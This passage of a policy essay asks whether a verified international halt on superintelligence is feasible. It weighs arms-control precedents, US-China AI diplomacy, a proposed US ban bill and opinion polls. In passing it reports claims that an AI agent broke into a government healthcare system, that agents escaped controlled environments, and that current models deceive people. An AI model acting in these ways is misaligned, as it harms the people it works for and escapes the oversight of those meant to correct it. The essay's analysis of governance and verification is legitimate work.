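In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections, but allowing them is too risky. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. They also place AI in the dead zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it.

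That forecast is about AI systems and their code. It applies less to limits on chips, because Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are big and need a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. An inspector who checked one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

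A halt would avoid part of the problem because it covers both civilian and military training. Inspectors would not have to tell the two apart, though they would still have to tell training from inference. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the cost to their economies would have been enormous. A halt would also restrict civilian uses to make checking easier, but it would give up less, because people would keep the AI they already have. An agreement that limited only military AI would cost less but would probably be impossible to check.

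Limits on research into AI methods would be even harder to verify than limits on chips. The research is hard to tell from ordinary programming, and inspectors who look closely enough to recognise a forbidden method will also learn a company's most valuable secrets.

Daley adds that the trade-off can get worse over time. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, and sceptics on the other side point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but would also let them infer more secrets from the same records. How much doubt to accept is then a political decision. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, though neither number came from seismologists. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, which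 both continued for decades.

### Limits that outsiders could check

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 had no inspectors. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. No country could hide a whole fleet, but spies could not detect small excesses in tonnage, and Italy and Japan built cruisers over the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons per ship.

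The limits held for almost 15 years. The powers competed instead in cruisers, whose total number the treaty did not limit, until a second treaty in 1930 limited those too. Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. So rivals can restrain their most prestigious weapon if it is conspicuous and slow to build. This is encouraging for a limit on huge data centres, but developers could then compete on better training methods, which would be much harder to count than cruisers.

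The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty that phased out a profitable civilian product, the refrigerants and propellants called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments banned them. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the treaty has eliminated nearly 99 percent of the substances it controls. Governments report their own production, but anyone with the right instruments can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

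The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a worldwide ban can survive both commercial interests and cheating. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and no country expected CFCs to give it power over the others. Foreign scientists could also detect secret CFC production by measuring the air, which they could not do for a secret training run.

### Agreements that needed inspectors

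The closest precedent for a halt failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control everything from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would have had wide powers to inspect, and no country could have vetoed punishing a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and was already building its own.

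A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. According to the LessWrong essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations continued until the Soviet bomb test of 1949, and the commission dissolved in 1952. The plan never took effect, so no one had the chance to cheat. Seeing what happened to Hiroshima had made Stalin want a bomb more. The plan's failure is evidence against a halt, particularly one that would freeze an American lead.

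The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, had a narrower aim. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors had to see inside. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted this access because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany had no secret bomb programme, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

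Iraq, Libya and North Korea all cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

The NPT is good evidence that the United States and China could keep most other countries from building superintelligence, but not that they would stop themselves. Its most powerful members gave up almost nothing, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. The treaty could also survive a few failures, whereas a single failure would defeat a halt on superintelligence if MIRI is right about misalignment.

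The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, is the strongest case of two hostile powers accepting intrusive inspections. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Satellites could not track these missiles because their launchers were mobile. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets.

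In the second round they proposed monitoring a single factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals mostly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that political upheaval at home can open the way to an agreement between enemies, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The treaty also fits that argument, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985.

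The INF inspections ended in 2001 as planned. American officials later said Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in 2008, but the United States did not formally accuse Russia until 2014. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The case supports a complaint by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, that Washington is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

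On balance, the INF Treaty supports the case for a deal on AI, provided engineers can build an equivalent of that sensor. But the missiles it banned were a small part of each country's arsenal. Both countries could still destroy each other many times over, so neither had much to gain by cheating.

### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing.

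The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then expanded its own biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

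This is the most worrying case for a halt, because a great power cheated on a huge scale from the start, in a technology with many legitimate uses. It also casts doubt on whistleblowing in closed states, since about 15 years passed before a senior insider reached the West, even though the programme had tens of thousands of employees.

Members of the convention later negotiated over inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley mentions disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls, all of which would come up again with AI. A right to inspect is also not enough. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, observes that states do not call for challenge inspections when the suspect is backed by a great power. It suggests that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically,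 so that no government has to make an accusation. Under the draft halt agreement, the United States and China could each veto an inspection, so an automatic trigger would help only if both first gave up that veto.

### Former enemies as allies

MIRI thinks all these treaties are imperfect models for a halt. Nonproliferation keeps a weapon away from newcomers, whereas a halt would stop everyone, including the leaders. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes a different comparison, with rivals who joined forces against an urgent threat. It lists seven such coalitions:

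- Athens and Sparta against Persia, 481–479 BC
- Spain, Venice and the Papal States against the Ottomans, 1571–1573
- Britain and France against Russia in the Crimean War, 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars
- Russia and Japan in the First World War, nine years after fighting each other
- Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against the Axis
- the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan, 1936–1946
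- the United States and its partners, with Iran fighting in parallel, against Islamic State

At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40 percent of American output, which shows that states will make huge sacrifices if they are frightened enough. The comparison also shows that Washington and Beijing would not have to trust or like each other to cooperate. MIRI admits that superintelligence is not an external enemy in the usual sense, and that people could doubt whether the threat is clear or can be defeated, but it expects the danger to become clearer with time.

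In most of these coalitions, though, the enemy was already attacking. Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance in the summer of 1939, when it might have deterred Hitler. Stalin made a pact with Germany instead, and joined Britain only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. If governments unite against a superintelligence only after it attacks, they will be too late.

The coalitions were also short-lived, as MIRI acknowledges, because they last only as long as the threat. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists were fighting each other again by 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country. Even at the height of the wartime alliance, Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets from the United States. A common enemy did not stop the allies from competing for the weapon that would matter most after the war, and a halt would have to prevent that kind of competition,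 possibly for decades.

MIRI chose seven coalitions that formed and left out those that didn't, so the list shows that such alliances are possible but not how likely they are. Opponents of a treaty also choose their cases. For example, a July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy predicts that China would cheat on an AI agreement, as Germany did on the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did on nuclear treaties. But Coe and Vaynman report that the British and the French thought the intrusive inspections under Versailles had worked. British officials became worried when the inspectors started to leave.

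Larger collections of cases are better evidence, but they also have gaps. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Washington treaty had no inspectors because it didn't need them, so a lack of oversight is not always the weakness that Wan and colleagues consider it to be. A list of signed agreements also leaves out failures such as the Baruch Plan. Vaynman and Volpe include failed negotiations, which makes their gloomier result harder to dismiss.

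### What is different about AI

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, including how easily states can verify a limit and how much they would give up by accepting one. It rates AI the hardest to control on all eight. This is too pessimistic. Frontier training still needs thousands of scarce chips in buildings that satellites can see, yet the paper calls AI unobservable because it is software and considers the field cheap to enter. Four other differences are harder to dispute.

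Private companies build frontier AI, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. In 1922, a government could end its part in the naval arms race by no longer ordering battleships. A government today would have to stop the race among its own companies as well as the one with its rival. Companies can also weaken checks on compliance. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets.

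AI also earns far more from civilian uses than anything states have given up before. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of sales at DuPont, their largest producer, and the company could hope to sell the replacements. A company whose whole business is building better models would have no obvious replacement to sell under a halt.

There has also been no AI catastrophe to frighten governments. The Montreal Protocol gives some hope, because governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, although scientists could already measure the hole. The nearest equivalent for AI is the breach of Hugging Face in July, and the damage was small enough for a government to treat it as only a security failure.

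Finally, superintelligence might give one country control of the world, which a few extra battleships or medium-range missiles would not have done. Daley argues that if a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept even a system that only gave its rival warning. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could see every violation immediately and learn nothing else, a deal would be possible no matter how valuable the prize was. A cheat would gain no head start, so both sides would be at least as well off as in an open race.

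The two views are compatible, because in Coe and Vaynman's model the state that holds back has to receive something in return. The more the United States expected to gain by winning, the more China would have to offer to get it to stop. A government that believes it can control a superintelligence might demand more than its rival could offer, while one that believes it can't might stop for almost nothing. The model also depends on inspections, which states can't yet carry out for chips and may never be able to carry out for research.

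## Would governments accept limits now?

No known agreement between the United States and China limits how capable an AI system either country may build. The two governments have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and to keep people involved in major military decisions, but none of these commitments prohibits a company in either country from racing to superintelligence.

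The concessions a government has already made are better evidence of the limits it would accept than anything its leaders say. A binding law is therefore stronger evidence than a joint statement, which is stronger evidence than one leader's speech. Bills show what some legislators want, and polls show what people say when their answers have no consequences for them.

### What is binding so far

On 16 November, three days before President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on China's access to AI chips. This is the US government's most recent binding action on AI, and it slows Chinese development without limiting American development. It shows that the administration will use the law to protect the US lead, but not that it would give up any of that lead in exchange for a limit on both countries.

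At home, the administration has relied on voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, he and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Courts cannot enforce the accord, and it does not limit what the companies may build. Auditors could still collect evidence needed for a later law.

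The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it sets no upper limit on training.

American voters have been stricter than Congress about data centres, passing 46 of 47 measures restricting them in November's midterm elections (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But a company that can't build in one county can try the next. The votes are also weak evidence about superintelligence, because many people oppose data centres over electricity bills, water or noise. They do show that voters will accept some economic cost to restrain the industry.

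### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, so the promise was easy to make, but neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

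At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and the AI channel could fail in the same way. A government might also decide that an incident that embarrassed one of its own companies was not serious enough to report. At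 best, the channel would stop a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, but it wouldn't slow anyone's research.

The agreement on military decisions, reached in Shenzhen on 19 November, is vague. The Straits Times quotes Bessent saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. A drone that chooses and attacks a truck by itself would break the first version but probably not the second.

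VOA reports that the promise does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so no text settles which version the leaders meant. Even the stricter version might change little, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but not in control of it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

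Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", the clearest official confirmation that it was not meant to limit AI development.

Trump summarized the summit by saying the two sides thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what that meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which relays an NBC interview. The phrase could mean the incident channel, the military promise, shared testing methods or something the two governments have yet to discuss. Still, Trump's position has shifted slightly since September, when he wanted no new guardrails.

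It is also unclear whether the dialogue has taken place. Officials had scheduled a round for November, and Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue. Accounts of the summit describe the two leaders discussing AI but don't mention a working session between their experts. Such a session matters because experts, not presidents, would have to work out how to test a model or verify a limit.

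The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. They will have to divide their time between AI and trade. In Shenzhen they discussed farm purchases, rare earths, oil shipments and tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods, and agreed to maintain a trade truce that is due to expire in January. A trade dispute could easily end the AI talks. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over US weapons sales to Taiwan.

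### What Trump rejects

At the UN General Assembly in September, Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In Shenzhen he again rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "stifle" the technology, VOA reports. He called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful".

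His objection to globalist regulation, read literally, rules out a world authority but not a deal between himself and Xi. The two-member council in Scher and colleagues' draft might even suit him, since it could not act without American consent. His objection to stifling AI is much harder to satisfy, because any limit worth verifying would stop American companies from building something they wanted.

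Trump also told the General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He now uses the word for all AI, and Common Dreams thinks he was unaware of its technical meaning. He may therefore not have meant to reject a halt, and may not have a settled view on machines that could escape human control.

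His belief that AI is almost completely good is a bigger obstacle to limits than his choice of words. Better inspections would not be enough to change his mind, because he sees so little risk. He would have to become more worried about AI, or China would have to offer him something he valued more than the lead in AI.

### What China proposes

China's official position is more favorable to international rules, but not necessarily to limits. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says that AI must always remain under human control and gives the United Nations a central role. It also opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that cut countries off from the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American export controls.

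In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China's accompanying action plan covers safety, but also calls for shared computing infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries. An organisation built on this plan would do more to spread AI than to restrain it. The US government would also see it as a way for China to set the world's AI standards.

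China's leaders share some concerns with people who want a halt. The 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which guides regulators and companies, treats loss of human control as a risk to prevent, and Xi has mentioned the same danger. But the framework doesn't set a ceiling on capability or offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres. A rival that can't inspect the laboratories has little reason to trust a promise to keep AI under human control.

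The United States wants to keep its chip controls and avoid international bodies, while China wants an international body and an end to the controls. One possible bargain would let China buy more chips if it told inspectors where the chips were and what they were computing. That would give the United States information it now has to get from spies.

But that bargain would reduce the American lead in computing power, which the administration considers its best protection. It might also appeal to China less than it once would have, since Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are already allowed to buy. Washington will have less to offer as China builds its own chip industry.

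### The United Nations and smaller powers

On 23 September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. AI executives were urging the UN to act the same day American legislators introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Security Council can make decisions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 22 September, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would not rein AI in.

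The General Assembly created two weaker bodies in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists who assess the evidence on AI. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The dialogue can't make rules, and neither body deals with military AI.

The scientific panel would lack power, but with scientists from both the United States and China, it could bring the two countries' estimates of the danger closer together. This would happen only if officials trusted the panel more than their own advisers.

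Some legislators in smaller countries want much stricter limits. By December 2025, over 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and members of a Canadian parliamentary committee have heard the case for a halt. But binding rules could fall well short of a ban, and legislators' support doesn't commit their governments.

Incidents may do more to change governments' minds. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports Sanders's claim that Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's healthcare system. Sanders called it the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a government. He also quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Countries like Australia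 and Britain face the dangers of American and Chinese AI but have no say in how companies build it.

A few less powerful countries have leverage over the United States and China. Chipmakers depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory in AI chips. If the Netherlands and South Korea withheld these products together, they could slow AI development in both great powers. But they would lose a large part of their export income and defy the United States, and South Korea depends on American troops for its defence. So they are more likely to strengthen an agreement between the United States and China than to force one.

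### A bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most ambitious proposal in any American legislature. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced it on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on 23 September.

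Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned AGI too. The definition in the introduced bill covers AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", according to their press release in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, even if it is worse than people at most other things.

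The second part of the definition is closer to what people fear, but harder to test, because inspectors can't safely run a trial of whether a system could overthrow a government. The bill therefore also restricts what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Casar has said the bill would also stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans.

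Precursors give regulators something to look for before it is too late. Rules based on them could also cover many AI systems, because today's models can already deceive people. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but much would depend on what degree of deception regulators considered dangerous.

The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The pause would apply to training above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about half the computation used to train GPT-4 and ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It would stop essentially all new frontier training, but a company could still train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

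The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the department got to work. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it in 2002, but federal agencies often need more than a year to write a major rule. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. After the pause, a developer would need the department to approve its plans before building an advanced model, and would need approval again before releasing it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable.

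Company decision-makers and people acting alone could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. These penalties would probably deter American executives, who have a great deal to lose, but not a developer abroad.

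### Acting before China does

The sponsors try to deal with foreign developers through diplomacy. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, and the new department would work on them with the State Department. It would also support the ban with export controls. But the United States would pause without waiting for China to agree. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this.

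TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the serious objection that a purely American policy might help competitors overseas. The American lead is short enough that a one-year pause could leave China ahead.

One answer is that a domestic law would make an American promise more believable. China has seen one president sign agreements that the next abandoned, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whereas Congress would have to repeal a law before American companies could resume development. A bill that took full effect only once China adopted an equivalent ban would keep most of that advantage without risking America's lead, but it would also let China delay the full ban for as long as it liked.

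An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer endorsed the bill by name, though it would restrict their employers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that a ban "can't wait until 2027". Others who worry about AI have not called for a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured".

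A less ambitious bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has not moved quickly either since senators from both parties introduced it in September 2025. It would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders's bill. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A company that ignored the law for a year would owe at least $365 million, about a quarter of one percent of Meta's expected capital spending this year. Only one of the 28 members of the Senate committee responsible for the bill has co-sponsored it, LegisLetter reports.

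### What the midterms change

Sanders's bill is still in committee and will expire with this Congress. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", but such a declaration has legal effect only when a president makes it. According to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026), Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when he will have a Senate majority behind him.

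A Democratic majority in the Senate can hold hearings, compel executives to testify and bring the bill to a vote, but passing it would be hard. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so Sanders would need Republican votes even if every Democrat supported him. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. His term runs until January 2029, by which time Amodei and others expect AI to be doing much of the work of improving itself.

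Democrats are not united on a ban either. Sanders and Casar speak for the party's progressive wing, and they wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. Other Democrats prefer regulation. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that several possible 2028 presidential candidates have published their own plans. The party may therefore not settle its position until it chooses a nominee.

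A narrower measure has better prospects. Congress could require testing, incident reports or research on verification, and attach the requirement to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills after AI agents escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov. These measures would help build the "off switch" that MIRI wants and give American negotiators something to offer, though they would not limit development.

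A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, so neither party could approve one alone. Trump makes a ban unlikely, but if he wanted a limit, he could get it through the Senate more easily than a Democratic president could, because Republicans would be more likely to support a deal he had made.

### What people say in polls

Sanders relies heavily on public opinion. He cites a Gallup finding that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, and he says 81 percent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. Giella reports that in a Politico poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. One respondent could take "moderate" to mean 2 percent and another 40 percent. Apart from the question about local data centres, none of these questions measured support for a government ban.

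Campaign groups have asked the public more directly. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted fast development with little regulation. In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 percent favoured banning AI that is smarter than humans. Both sponsors want strict limits, so they had an interest in the answers, although YouGov is an established pollster.

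The 64 percent in the American survey also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who trust the companies to prove their systems safe next year. Proof of safety sounds like a normal requirement for a new product, and respondents might feel differently if they knew that there is no accepted way to provide it.

A 2025 Gallup survey did include a downside to regulation. About 3,100 American adults chose between rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and faster development with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules. That is encouraging for supporters of a slowdown, but slower progress is an abstract downside, and Gallup didn't mention a recession, a missed medical treatment or a Chinese lead.

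Chinese opinion seems more favourable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample was online and more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The survey suggests that China's leaders, who don't have to win elections, face less public pressure to accept a ban on superintelligence than American leaders do. It doesn't show that the Chinese public would oppose a ban, since people can like today's AI and still fear superintelligence.

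Support for an arms control proposal can fall sharply once a poll question mentions cheating. In May 1982, a *New York Times* and CBS News poll found that 72 percent of Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Most of the same people opposed a freeze that would leave the Soviets ahead or let either side cheat undetected. The first question did not mention these flaws, so respondents could imagine a freeze that worked.

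A campaign against an AI treaty would raise the same doubts about China, and supporters could not honestly promise that inspectors would catch every violation. If a third of the 64 percent in the American poll turned against a ban for this reason, support would fall to about 43 percent. An AI disaster could instead increase support. Politicians who vote for limits now can't be sure that voters will still support them once the drawbacks are felt.

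Public support for the nuclear freeze had some effect in Washington. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a freeze in May 1983, but President Reagan never accepted the idea. He won re-election by a landslide the next year, and in 1987 he signed the INF Treaty, which let Soviet inspectors into the United States.
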